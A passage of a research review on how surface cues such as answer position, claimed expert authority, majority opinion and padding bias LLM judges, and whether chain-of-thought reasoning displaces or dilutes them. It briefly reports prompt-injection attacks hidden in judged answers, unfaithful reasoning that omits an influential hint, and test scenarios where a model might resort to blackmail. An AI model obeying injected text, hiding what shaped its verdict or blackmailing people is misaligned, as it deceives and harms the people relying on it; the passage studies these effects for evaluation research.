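Averaging over items can make a constant cue look weaker than it is. Suppose half the items have a content weight of 4, half have 0, and the cue weight is 1 on all of them. Overall accuracy falls from 74% to 61% when the cue is present, which corresponds to a cue weight of only 0.6. If reasoning makes a judge certain about some items and leaves it guessing on others, the pooled estimate will drop even though the cue's weight on each item is the same. Experimenters can avoid this by running each item many times, or by fitting a statistical model that gives every item its own content weight.

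Repeated runs are also necessary because the relevant log-odds are those over all the chains of thought the judge might have written. When a judge answers directly, an experimenter can often read off the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. After a chain of thought, those probabilities follow a text that may already have named the winner, so they are usually close to 0 or 1 and describe only that one text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a single chain of thought is a poor guide to a reasoning model, since the same prompt can lead to many different ones.

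### The tie test

When two answers are equally good, the content weight is zero and only the cue can affect the choice. If reasoning has displaced the cue, the judge should choose the cued answer 50% of the time. If reasoning has only diluted the cue, a cue weight of 1 still produces 73%, the same as without reasoning. The two outcomes differ by 23 points, compared with 7 on the clear conflict items above, so a much smaller experiment can distinguish them.

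Ties are easy to build when the surface cue is position. An experimenter can put the same answer in both slots or, as Zheng and colleagues did, use two answers that one model wrote to the same question. When the cue is padding, the natural pair is an answer and a padded copy of it.

Human raters may call two different answers a tie when the judge slightly prefers one. Putting the cue on each answer in turn largely cancels out the effect of that preference. Suppose the cue adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing an answer, and the judge prefers A by 0.5. The judge then chooses A 82% of the time when A has the cue, and B 62% of the time when B has it. On average it chooses the answer with the cue 72% of the time, close to the 73% expected if it had no preference between the answers.

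The test works less well for authority. When two answers are otherwise equal, a real expert's backing is a sensible tie-breaker, so a judge that follows it 73% of the time may be reasoning properly. If the expert is invented, the judge may favour the answer that cites the expert on some items and penalise it on others, and the two reactions could average out to 50% and look like displacement. Majority opinion raises the same problems, but position does not.

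The experiments also need to make judges pick a winner, because many standard prompts allow ties, and a tie doesn't show which answer the cue would have led the judge to choose.

A judge can fail the tie test and still ignore the cue on clear conflict items. This is what we would see if, according to the attenuation hypothesis, careful thought cancels a cue only when the content contradicts it, since the content of a tie does not. Such a judge would have a cue weight near 0 on conflict items and near 1 on ties, so an experiment needs both kinds of item to show the full pattern.

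### When reasoning sharpens every choice

Reasoning might also make a judge more decisive about everything. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, has a similar effect. For a judge that answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice. This also doubles the cue weight, even though the cue's weight relative to other features stays the same.

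In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three models make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000, and compared pairs of descriptions that differed only in sex or race. When thinking created a disagreement within a pair, the average gap between the two probabilities of "yes" rose from 0.024 to 0.835. When thinking removed a disagreement, the gap fell from 0.143 to 0.022. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because Pan and colleagues sorted the pairs by their outcomes and read the probabilities after a complete chain of thought. Still, it shows why a larger cue weight after reasoning does not necessarily mean that the judge has come to treat the cue as more important.

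The ratio of cue weight to content weight distinguishes the two explanations. It measures the cue's effect relative to that of a typical quality gap, and it stays the same when all log-odds grow by the same factor. In the dilution example, the ratio fell from 1 to 1/3.

To compute the ratio, experimenters have to deliberately vary the content as well as the cue. Persuasion researchers do this with strong and weak arguments, as in the answering machine experiment. In *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001) had students read a message against government controls on acid rain. Students new to the message responded differently to its strong and weak versions, but those who had already heard it even once did not. Garcia-Marques and Mackie take this as a sign that familiarity made students read less analytically. For a language model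 judge, the equivalent is to replace the worse answer with an even worse one and measure how far the log-odds move.

The next table applies these measures to four imaginary judges.

| Judge | Content weight | Cue weight | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with a misleading cue | Cued answer chosen on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Reasoning displaces the cue | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
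| Reasoning dilutes the cue | 3 | 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Reasoning sharpens everything | 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 95% |

The cue weight itself matters when ranking chatbots that are close in quality, because it decides near-ties, but the ratio is needed to tell how large a quality gap the cue can overturn.

### Process dissociation

Psychologists faced a similar problem in separating deliberate from automatic influences on a single response. In 1991, the memory researcher Larry Jacoby introduced a method for this called process dissociation. *What Mistakes Disclose* (Payne, 2008) explains it through an experiment in which people studied a list of names and learned that none was famous. Later they had to pick out the famous names from a mixed list. People who remembered studying a name could reject it. If they had forgotten, the name still felt familiar, and a day later they often mistook that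 familiarity for fame.

Pitting memory against familiarity in this way shows that familiarity has an effect, but not how large it is, because successful memory hides it. Jacoby therefore added a condition in which both pointed to the same response. For a judge, the two conditions are a cue on the worse answer and a cue on the better one. Let C be the probability that the content controls the verdict, and A the probability that the judge picks the cued answer when control fails. Then:

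- probability of a correct verdict with a helpful cue = C + A(1 − C)
- probability of a wrong verdict with a misleading cue = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the second from the first gives C, and dividing the second by 1 − C gives A.

The following numbers are invented. Without reasoning, a judge is right 95% of the time when the cue is helpful and wrong 25% of the time when it is misleading. C is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and A is 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83. With reasoning, accuracy with a helpful cue rises to 98% and the error rate with a misleading cue falls to 8%, which gives C = 0.90 and A = 0.80. The judge makes fewer errors, but when control fails, it still falls back on the cue almost as often as before. If reasoning had removed the cue's influence altogether, A would be 0.5, the same as for a judge that guesses.

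With equal numbers of helpful and misleading items, A is the share of all errors that go in the cue's direction. Without reasoning, the judge makes 25 such errors for every 5 in the other direction, and with reasoning 8 for every 2. A good judge makes so few errors that a few more can change A considerably. In a test with 100 items of each kind, two extra errors on helpful items would lower A for the judge with reasoning from 0.80 to 0.67.

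People asked to think carefully can show the pattern in these invented numbers. In *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making*, Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006) gave 40 students problems such as choosing between a draw with 2 winning tickets in 10 and one with 19 in 100. The second draw has worse odds but tempts people because it has more winning tickets. In the matching version, it had 21 winners in 100, so the tempting choice was also the right one. Half of the students believed the study was about intuition, and half believed it was about scientific reasoning. The scientific reasoning group gave the tempting answer less often when it conflicted with the statistics (47% of the time, compared with 59%). Their estimated control was higher (0.33, compared with 0.10), but the two groups' reliance on the tempting shortcut did not differ significantly (0.76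 and 0.70).

With 19 students left in each group for the analysis, the study could easily have missed a real change in reliance on the shortcut. But Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment with 112 students, where memorising a seven-digit number instead of a single digit reduced control and left that reliance largely unchanged. In another experiment, practice on problems that the shortcuts solve correctly increased reliance on the shortcuts but did not affect control, so the method can detect such a change.

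The equations assume that control and cue reliance are statistically independent, and that each is equally strong whether the cue helps or misleads. Curran and Hintzman (1995) challenged the first assumption in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*. They argued that if the two processes are correlated across items, the method can underestimate the automatic one by enough to produce a false dissociation. Jacoby, Toth and Begg (1997) replied with a defense of the method, *In defense of functional independence*. Another critique, *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory*, reports that estimates of familiarity, which is supposed to be automatic, changed with people's attention and with the mix of items in the test. Ferreira and colleagues found a correlation near zero between their two estimates, but they calculated both with equations that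 assume independence.

The objection also applies to language model judges. Suppose half the items are easy but carry a strong cue (C = 0.9, A = 0.9), and half are hard with a weaker cue (C = 0.5, A = 0.6). Pooling them gives an A of 0.65. If reasoning raises control (C) on the easy items to 1 and changes nothing else, the pooled A drops to 0.60. The judge appears to rely slightly less on the cue, but only because it no longer makes mistakes on the items where the cue was strongest.

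Jacoby's equations also make a less obvious assumption, that the cue decides only when control fails. Lindsay and Jacoby proposed an alternative in 1994, in which the automatic process decides whenever it is active and control decides only when the automatic process is inactive. Naming the ink colour of a printed colour word works like this, since people tend to read the word first. For the invented judge, the alternative equations put the probability that the cue decides the verdict at 0.20 without reasoning and 0.06 with it, while control barely changes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The same four accuracies therefore suggest a large step towards displacement under the alternative equations, but an unchanged fallback on the cue under Jacoby's.

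Both versions fit four accuracies perfectly, so choosing between them requires more conditions. An experimenter could strengthen the cue, for instance by raising the claimed majority from 60% to 90%, and separately make the content harder to evaluate. The better version is the one in which the first change mainly affects the cue estimate and the second mainly affects the control estimate. Ferreira and colleagues compared the two versions in roughly this way in people. Jacoby's original equations fit their data better, but a comparison in people cannot settle which version describes a language model.

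Finally, the method fails when a judge makes no errors on misleading items, because A is then zero whatever the cue's real influence. Ferreira and colleagues excluded 2.5% of participants for this reason in their first experiment and 34.6% in their last. Payne advises against tasks that are too easy or too hard, so testing a strong reasoning judge requires pairs that it still sometimes gets wrong.

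### The transplant test

The tests so far show whether a cue affects the verdict, but not whether it does so directly or by shaping the reasoning, because a cue that steers the reasoning also has a positive weight. Checking whether the written reasoning mentions the cue doesn't settle this either. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought may omit an influential hint because it is an incomplete summary of the model's computation, without misrepresenting the rest.

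A more direct approach is to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the reasoning. The experimenter has the judge reason about each item twice, once with the cue in the prompt and once without. The experimenter then inserts each piece of reasoning into both versions of the prompt, and the judge writes only the verdict. The invented numbers below show how often a judge would choose the worse, cued answer under three pure outcomes.

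| Cue in the prompt | Reasoning written under the cue | Displacement | Coexistence | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 30% | 30% |

A judge could also show both effects. If the effects add in log-odds, it would choose the cued answer 30% of the time in each of the middle rows and 62% of the time in the last row.

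Macar and colleagues carried out part of this design. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence, placed the resulting fragments after the same question without the hint, and had the model complete each one 100 times.

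The model gave the hinted answer more often as the fragment got longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Across all chains of thought, the word "Wait", which often signals that the model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes it as a series of small choices about which point to raise next, each of which hidden information can bias.

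The result is consistent with steering, but the selection of the texts weakens the evidence. A chain of thought that ends in answer B will usually contain arguments for B, even if the prompt had no hint, and those arguments would push another run towards B. A stricter test would transplant a random sample of the reasoning written under the hint, or compare the chosen texts with unhinted reasoning that also ended in B. The experiment also never placed unhinted reasoning in a hinted prompt, so it can't measure the hint's direct effect.

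*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) describes a fuller crossing of evidence and reasoning in diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The prompt contains correct or corrupted evidence, and the experimenters replace the model's reasoning with text from a run with the same evidence, the opposite evidence or none. In two further conditions, they replace it with blanks or with the opposite-evidence text after shuffling its tokens. Shuffling keeps the words but removes the argument, so if the shuffled text moved the answer as much as the intact text, the words alone would explain the effect. In a test of judges, shuffled reasoning could show whether repeated mentions of "published reference" are enough to sway the verdict.

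The model may also treat transplanted text as foreign. Earlier researchers, such as Lanham, Chen and colleagues in *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, added mistakes to chains of thought or paraphrased them. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model itself produced when they repeatedly resampled it at the same point. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing sentiments such as doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences the same model had written in other contexts all had effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

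Transplanted reasoning may therefore fail to change a judge's verdict only because the text is unfamiliar, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the cue has no steering effect. The risk is greatest when the reasoning mentions the cue. A sentence about Hallam's book makes no sense in a prompt without the book, but removing all such sentences would discard the most obvious cases of steering. Comparing only texts that never mention the cue avoids such mismatches and gives a lower bound on the steering effect.

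If the reasoning ends with "so B is better", the judge will nearly always write B, and the prompt will seem to have no direct effect. Experimenters can avoid this by cutting the text at several points before its conclusion, as Macar and colleagues did.

### Which judges to compare

All of these tests require a version of the judge without reasoning. A same-weights comparison switches one model's reasoning on and off. Pan and colleagues switched it off by giving the model an empty, already closed thinking section, so that it had to answer immediately. A sibling comparison uses a reasoning model and a related model with different training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of decision biases, Kraishan (2026) used both kinds because reasoning could not be switched off in two of the reasoning models. Kraishan considers the same-weights results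 cleaner evidence, since siblings also differ in their weights.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) that ordinary instruction-tuned models, reasoning models and models trained to imitate a reasoning model rely on their chains of thought in different ways. If a reasoning model resists padding better than its instruction-tuned counterpart, its training may have made it less sensitive to length even before it writes any reasoning.

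Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off also has a weakness, because a model may behave oddly when it can't reason. Pan and colleagues tested, among other models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that refused to answer most questions about reoffending once its thinking section was empty. Only 1,430 of 5,000 pairs remained usable, and these may not be typical. Turning reasoning off also doesn't mean that a model's judgments are purely intuitive. Damian and Sherman (2013) argue similarly that instructing people to think consciously or unconsciously probably evokes both rule-based and intuitive processes in each case.

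Testing three judges better separates the effect of writing a chain of thought from other differences between models: an ordinary model, a reasoning model with its reasoning off, and the same reasoning model with its reasoning on. Suppose their cue weights are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3. In a sibling comparison, which includes only the first and third judges, the whole reduction of 0.7 would appear to come from reasoning. But only 0.1 of it depends on the judge writing a chain of thought, and the other 0.6 comes from whatever else distinguishes the two models.

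Raising the limit on reasoning tokens may not make a model reason for longer. Kraishan logged the reasoning tokens GPT-5.1 used and found an average of 116 to 118 whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. A flat result across those limits therefore can't show whether longer reasoning has an effect. Sorting verdicts by actual length is also unreliable, because models often write more about harder items, where the content gives weaker evidence and a cue flips more verdicts. It is safer to assign the limit at random, check that the actual length changed, and compare verdicts on the same item across limits.

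### What each test predicts

| Test | Displacement | Coexistence, including dilution | Steering | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue weight on conflict items | Near 0 with reasoning | Above 0, and unchanged under pure dilution | Above 0, possibly higher than without reasoning | Few errors near 100% accuracy; pooling of unlike items |
| Ratio of cue weight to content weight | Near 0 | Above 0, and lower if content gains weight | Above 0, possibly higher | The size of the quality gap chosen for comparison |
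| Tie test | Cued answer chosen 50% of the time | Above 50%, as often as without reasoning under pure dilution | Above 50%, possibly more often than without reasoning | The cue may be a fair tie-breaker |
| Process dissociation | Errors split evenly, so A is near 0.5 | Errors still lean towards the cue | Errors lean towards the cue as much or more | Correlated processes; which process takes priority |
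| Transplant test | Neither the cue nor reasoning written under it matters | The cue in the prompt matters | Reasoning written under the cue matters | The judge may ignore foreign text |
| Same-weights comparison | Cue weight falls to about 0 when reasoning is on | Cue weight stays above 0 | Cue weight stays above 0 and may rise | Odd behaviour or refusals with reasoning off |
| Sibling comparison | Reasoning model has a cue weight near 0 | Both models have a cue weight above 0 | Both above 0, possibly higher in the reasoning model | Differences in training |

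## Judges with and without reasoning

Three research groups have tested how surface cues affect judges with and without reasoning. One concluded that reasoning makes judges more robust, another that it makes them more prone to superficial biases, and the third found some of each. None tried to separate displacement from dilution, in which a cue keeps its weight but flips fewer verdicts. Their published tables allow a rough attempt to separate the two, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group measured.

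### The three comparisons

Researchers were using these planted notes before reasoning models existed. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes telling judges that 85% of people believed one system was better, or that the system liked oranges and apples. Later researchers adapted the wording that Ye and colleagues used in CALM.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3-70b. R1-70b is a version of that Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They also tested GPT-4o, without a reasoning counterpart. Four of their test sets contain pairs of answers with a known preference (general tasks, academic questions, Python code and factual accuracy). The other four contain exam questions in maths,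 chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options. Every set has 100 items, and the researchers averaged three runs. In the example prompt they print, they tell the judge to reply with a single letter, so the non-reasoning models probably wrote no explanation.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of answers sampled from RewardBench, which has four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Their estimates of the computation spent on output suggest that the model still wrote some text with reasoning off, about a quarter as much as with it on in Chat and about a seventh as much in Reasoning, so the baseline may not be entirely free of reasoning.

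Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, compared four reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts: R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, and the "thinking" versions of two Qwen3 models with the "instruct" versions. They measured each model's accuracy on existing sets of answer pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

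| Study | Comparison | Cues | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two sibling pairs | Authority, majority, position, irrelevant remark | Accuracy and robustness rate |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, reasoning on and off | Position, majority, labels, irrelevant remark, padding | Consistency |
| Huang and colleagues | Four sibling pairs | Length, specific-sounding detail and others | Accuracy on conflict items |

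### An expert's word on exam questions

For the exam questions, Wang and colleagues added an expert who endorses a wrong option. The expert in their history example is Professor Johnson, "a renowned history expert at Harvard University". The table gives the results for V3 and R1, with the log-odds and the last column calculated from the published accuracies.

| Subject | V3 accuracy, without and with the expert | R1 accuracy, without and with the expert | V3 shift in log-odds | R1 shift in log-odds | R1 accuracy if its shift equalled V3's |
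|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60%, 33% | 94%, 91% | 1.11 | 0.44 | 84% |
| Chemistry | 51%, 20% | 91%, 78% | 1.43 | 1.05 | 71% |
| History | 67%, 49% | 69%, 52% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 51% |
| Psychology | 78%, 66% | 82%, 70% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 71% |

In maths, the professor cue lowers V3's score by 27 points and R1's by only 3. Most of that difference comes from R1's higher starting point of 94%. If the cue had shifted R1's log-odds as much as V3's, R1 would still have lost only 10 points. The other 7 points of the difference come from R1's smaller shift. The same is true of chemistry, where an equal shift would have left R1 at 71% instead of 78%.

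In history and psychology, by contrast, R1 is barely more accurate than V3 without a planted cue, and the professor cue lowers both models' accuracy by about the same amount (18 and 17 points in history, 12 each in psychology). Reasoning seems to weaken the cue's influence only in subjects where it helps the judge find the answer. This fits the default-interventionist prediction that displacement depends on the judge having the knowledge it needs.

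However, the smaller shift in maths doesn't prove that the cue lost any weight. Suppose that R1 picks the right answer with certainty on 88 of the 100 maths questions and half the time on the other 12. Its accuracy is then 94%. If the professor cue has the same weight on every question as its pooled weight for V3, 1.11, the 88 answers stay right and accuracy on the other 12 falls from 50% to 25%. Overall accuracy falls to 91%, which is what Wang and colleagues measured. An unchanged cue weight can therefore account for the whole maths result if R1's answers are certain on most questions and uncertain on a few, as might well be the case for a judge that works through a calculation.

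The sample is also small, and R1's drop in maths is three questions in a hundred. If each condition is treated as 100 independent verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for R1's shift is roughly −0.6 to 1.5, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than V3's. Repeating the runs and using the same questions in both conditions should narrow this interval, but we can't tell from the published averages by how much.

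In the Llama pair, by contrast, the reasoning model, R1-70b, was easier to mislead than Llama 3.3. It lost more accuracy in maths (19 points against 12), history (32 against 17) and psychology (26 against 6). In log-odds, the professor moved R1-70b by 1.34 in history and 1.10 in psychology, compared with 0.72 and 0.31 for Llama 3.3. R1-70b was also less accurate before the professor appeared, at 61% against 69% in history and 71% against 76% in psychology, so its long chain of thought brought no gain in knowledge in those subjects.

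Chemistry is the exception, since R1-70b lost only 2 points of accuracy there and Llama 3.3 lost 20. But R1-70b changed its answer on 58% of the chemistry questions, and its accuracy stayed stable because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out. Without a rerun of the unchanged prompt, we can't tell how many of those changes the professor caused.

On the preference sets, the cue was a citation, such as one to an Oxford University Press book, attached to the worse answer. It often did not reduce accuracy, and on the set of general tasks accuracy rose by 8 points on average across the five judges. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may prompt a judge to check the claim more thoroughly. If long reasoning did the checking, the reasoning models should have gained the most, but GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gained 14 points, compared with 13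 for R1, 5 for R1-70b, 3 for V3 and 2 for Llama 3.3. The rise in accuracy also resembles a result from Lukassen and colleagues, whose judges marked an answer down for an invented citation wherever it appeared. Wang and colleagues never attached the citation to the better answer, so their data can't distinguish a more careful judge from one that dislikes odd references.

They also conclude that reasoning models resist authority better on preferences than on facts. This is hard to accept because, in the examples they print, the two kinds of set use different cues. The preference example adds a book title after an answer, which makes it look scholarly, whereas the factual example has a professor say which option is correct.

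### The opinion of the majority

For the majority cue, Wang and colleagues added a false note that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. In their table, R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four preference sets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of them. These results conflict with the paper's sub-heading above the table, which reads that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable to bandwagon bias".

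| Preference set | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | −45 | −36 | −56 | −44 | −11 |
| Academic questions | −36 | −17 | −32 | −35 | −7 |
| Python code | −30 | −16 | −30 | −12 | −7 |
| Factual accuracy | −19 | −13 | −28 | −20 | −4 |

These figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points, and they are better evidence than the maths result. V3 and R1 start from almost the same average accuracy, 71% and 70%, so a ceiling effect can't explain why R1 loses less. The average shift in log-odds is 1.40 for V3 and 0.88 for R1. If the verdicts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The majority's opinion probably influences R1 less than V3, but it still influences R1 a lot. On the general tasks, it lowered R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

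GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the least on every set. The differences between GPT-4o and V3 matter more for this cue than the differences between R1 and V3. Sibling comparisons in general call for caution, because ordinary differences in training can evidently change a judge's response to a cue by 30 points.

The judges also may not have been wrong to consider the majority cue. When the task is to say which of two answers people prefer, a poll of people is relevant evidence, and a judge that treats the poll as accurate should take it into account. This may be why the cue did much less damage on the exam questions, where the average loss across judges was 0 to 4 points.

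Those exam results are otherwise hard to use. For both reasoning models, the table's history entries are identical to its psychology entries, including the robustness rate. This is almost certainly a copying error, so only the maths and chemistry results are usable. In maths, R1 lost 10 points to the majority and V3 lost 2, which reverses the pattern for the professor. In chemistry, R1 gained 5 points and V3 lost 6.

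The baselines are also inconsistent. R1 answered 76% of the chemistry questions correctly before the majority note was added, but 91% before the professor's statement and 95% before an irrelevant remark. All three figures should measure the same thing. The gaps between them are too large to be explained by chance alone, and they are larger than most of the effects under study. In the position test, R1-70b got only about 9% of the psychology questions right with the options in their original order, which is about what guessing among ten options would achieve, yet its psychology baseline in the authority test was 71%. Something other than judgment must have failed in the position test, perhaps the step that reads the chosen letter from the model's output.

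### Position and irrelevant remarks

Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models consistently favour the last answer in a pair. The reasoning models favour it on most of the sets, but V3, a non-reasoning model, favours it much more strongly. On the general tasks, V3 picked the better answer 93% of the time when it came second and 39% of the time when it came first, a gap of 54 points. R1's gap was 25 points. Averaged over the four preference sets, the gap was 34 points for V3, 11 for R1 and 5 for R1-70b. Llama 3.3 favoured the first answer on the general tasks, picking the better answer 90% of the time when it came first and 65% of the time when it came second.

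Reasoning therefore seems to weaken the effect of order in the DeepSeek pair. The long chain of thought can't be the cause of the preference for the last answer, since V3 has that preference without one. The contrast between the models is even sharper on the exam questions, where moving the correct chemistry option from first place to last lowered V3's accuracy from 57% to 37%, and R1's from 92% to 91%. V3 favours early options on these questions but late answers in pairs, so its position bias depends on the format.

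Jayarao and colleagues also found that order mattered less when the judge reasoned, and their comparison has the advantage of using the same weights with and without reasoning. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for 91.3% of pairs with reasoning on, compared with 83.4% with it off. Nearly all of this gain came from pairs that are hard to judge without working something out. In the Reasoning category (maths and code), consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. In Chat, it was 95.25% with or without reasoning.

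The models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. The more recent judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested had little position bias even with reasoning turned off, so chain-of-thought reasoning may now have little of this bias left to correct.

The last cue Wang and colleagues planted was an irrelevant remark about one of the answers, such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend". They attached it to the better answer in one condition and the worse answer in another to see whether it made judges more or less likely to choose that answer. Most judges became less likely to choose it. On the general tasks, V3 was right 40% of the time when the remark was about the better answer and 90% of the time when it was about the worse one. For R1, the figures were 56% and 82%. The effect was roughly half as large with reasoning, but the remark still moved accuracy by 26 points. On the exam questions,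 R1's accuracy never changed by more than 4 points.

### Steadier verdicts or weaker cues?

Jayarao and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes Qwen3-4B more robust to all six biases they tested, because average consistency rose for each one. But they don't report how often the model's verdict stays the same when the input doesn't change, and without that baseline, consistency means little, as does the robustness rate.

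Their irrelevant remark can serve as a rough substitute. It says that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, feeds the dogs and is popular with the staff. If this remark has no real effect on the verdicts, those that change when it is added are mostly noise, and only the changes beyond that number are due to the cue. The last two columns show the changes that remain after subtracting that number.

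| What changed in the prompt | Same verdict, reasoning off | Same verdict, reasoning on | Extra changes, reasoning off | Extra changes, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about the animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Note that 90% prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Note about an assistant's social group | 87.8% | 93.2% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
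| Name of the assistant (Qwen3, ChatGPT or human expert) | 91.2% | 93.2% | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Jayarao and colleagues padded answers only in the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories, so the subtraction in the last row starts from the figures for the shelter remark in those two categories, 84.3% and 92.8%.

Only the effect of order clearly shrinks by this measure. The majority note flips about 2 extra verdicts in 100 in either mode. Jayarao and colleagues single out the gain of almost ten points under padding as an example of greater robustness, but that gain nearly vanishes here, because verdicts in the same categories became steadier by about the same amount under a remark about dogs. This result is an average, and the categories differ. The extra changes due to padding fell from 25 in 100 to 17 in Chat Hard, but rose from −4 to 2 in Reasoning.

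A negative number of extra changes suggests that the substitute baseline is imperfect. The shelter remark presents one assistant as kind and popular, and the model without reasoning may have been responding to that. The subtraction also doesn't distinguish a judge that turns against the majority from one that joins it, since both count as inconsistent. Subtracting the baseline is still fairer than using the raw gains.

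Reasoning also raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 79% in the Chat Hard category and from 77% to 96% in the Reasoning category. Dilution alone could therefore have produced the rise in consistency.

### Why two studies disagree about length

In their headline figures, Jayarao and colleagues find that reasoning reduces judges' bias toward longer answers, while Huang and colleagues find that it increases this bias. Huang and colleagues draw their evidence from two test sets. In BiasBench, the worse answer in each pair has some attractive surface feature, such as greater length. In LLMBar, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not, though it often looks more polished.

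| Ordinary and reasoning model | BiasBench accuracy | LLMBar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 81.25%, 65.00% | 76.49%, 79.00% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 82.50%, 67.50% | 67.71%, 79.31% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct and thinking | 81.25%, 77.50% | 59.25%, 83.07% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, instruct and thinking | 80.00%, 75.00% | 64.55%, 77.55% |

The reasoning model does worse on BiasBench and better on LLMBar in all four pairs. A good part of the loss on BiasBench comes from the items about length, where accuracy was 88% for V3 and 59% for R1, and 71% for Qwen2.5-32B and 53% for QwQ-32B. R1 also did worse than V3 where the bad answer contained specific-sounding detail or simply continued the user's text. R1 and V3 scored the same on the other three types of item.

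The percentages imply that BiasBench has only 80 items, 17 of them about length, and that V3 got 15 of the length items right and R1 got 10. A difference of five items is too small to support much of a conclusion. The overall difference of 13 items between V3 and R1 is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the other three pairs differ in the same direction.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

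Jayarao and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed only the reasoning mode and, slightly, the sampling settings. R1 and V3 also differ in training, so R1 might favour long, detailed answers even if it replied with one letter, without reasoning first.

The judges also differ in size. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B got 60% of the Chat Hard pairs right, and a chain of thought can help such a small model simply by improving its comprehension of the answers. V3 is far larger and already avoided the length trap in 15 of 17 cases, so reasoning could correct at most two of its judgments but could spoil as many as 15.

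Consistency can overstate a judge's resistance to length bias. If Qwen3-4B already prefers the worse answer, padding that answer will seldom change the verdict, and the item counts as consistent. Accuracy on BiasBench can understate resistance, because the benchmark has no version of each pair without the extra length. An error caused by misunderstanding the question therefore looks like one caused by the extra length.

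Finally, the studies used different pairs. RewardBench takes most of its Chat Hard category from LLMBar, where the reasoning models of Huang and colleagues also did better. Both studies suggest that reasoning helps a judge notice when an answer visibly fails to do what the user asked, whatever the answer's length.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the failures on BiasBench occur because reasoning judges tend to go through a list of qualities, and an answer can score well on qualities such as detail without being the better answer. That would be steering, because the padding would give the judge material for its argument. Another of their experiments makes this explanation more plausible. They asked judges to compare two answers overall, and then on a single quality on which the overall loser was better. R1 switched its choice as instructed in 95% of cases and V3 in 88%, and the reasoning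 model switched more often in all four pairs of models. A judge that follows criteria more closely should do better with good criteria and worse with criteria that reward padding. Their proposed remedy, PlanJudge, makes use of this by having the judge write a plan of what to check.

They also tested attacks in which the answer contains text written to manipulate the judge, such as an instruction to ignore the task. On average, the reasoning model resisted these attacks better in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, QwQ-32B did slightly worse than its non-reasoning counterpart. An instruction addressed to the judge is easy to recognise as illegitimate once the judge examines it, but extra length is harder to dismiss because longer answers are often better.

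### Text that looks like reasoning

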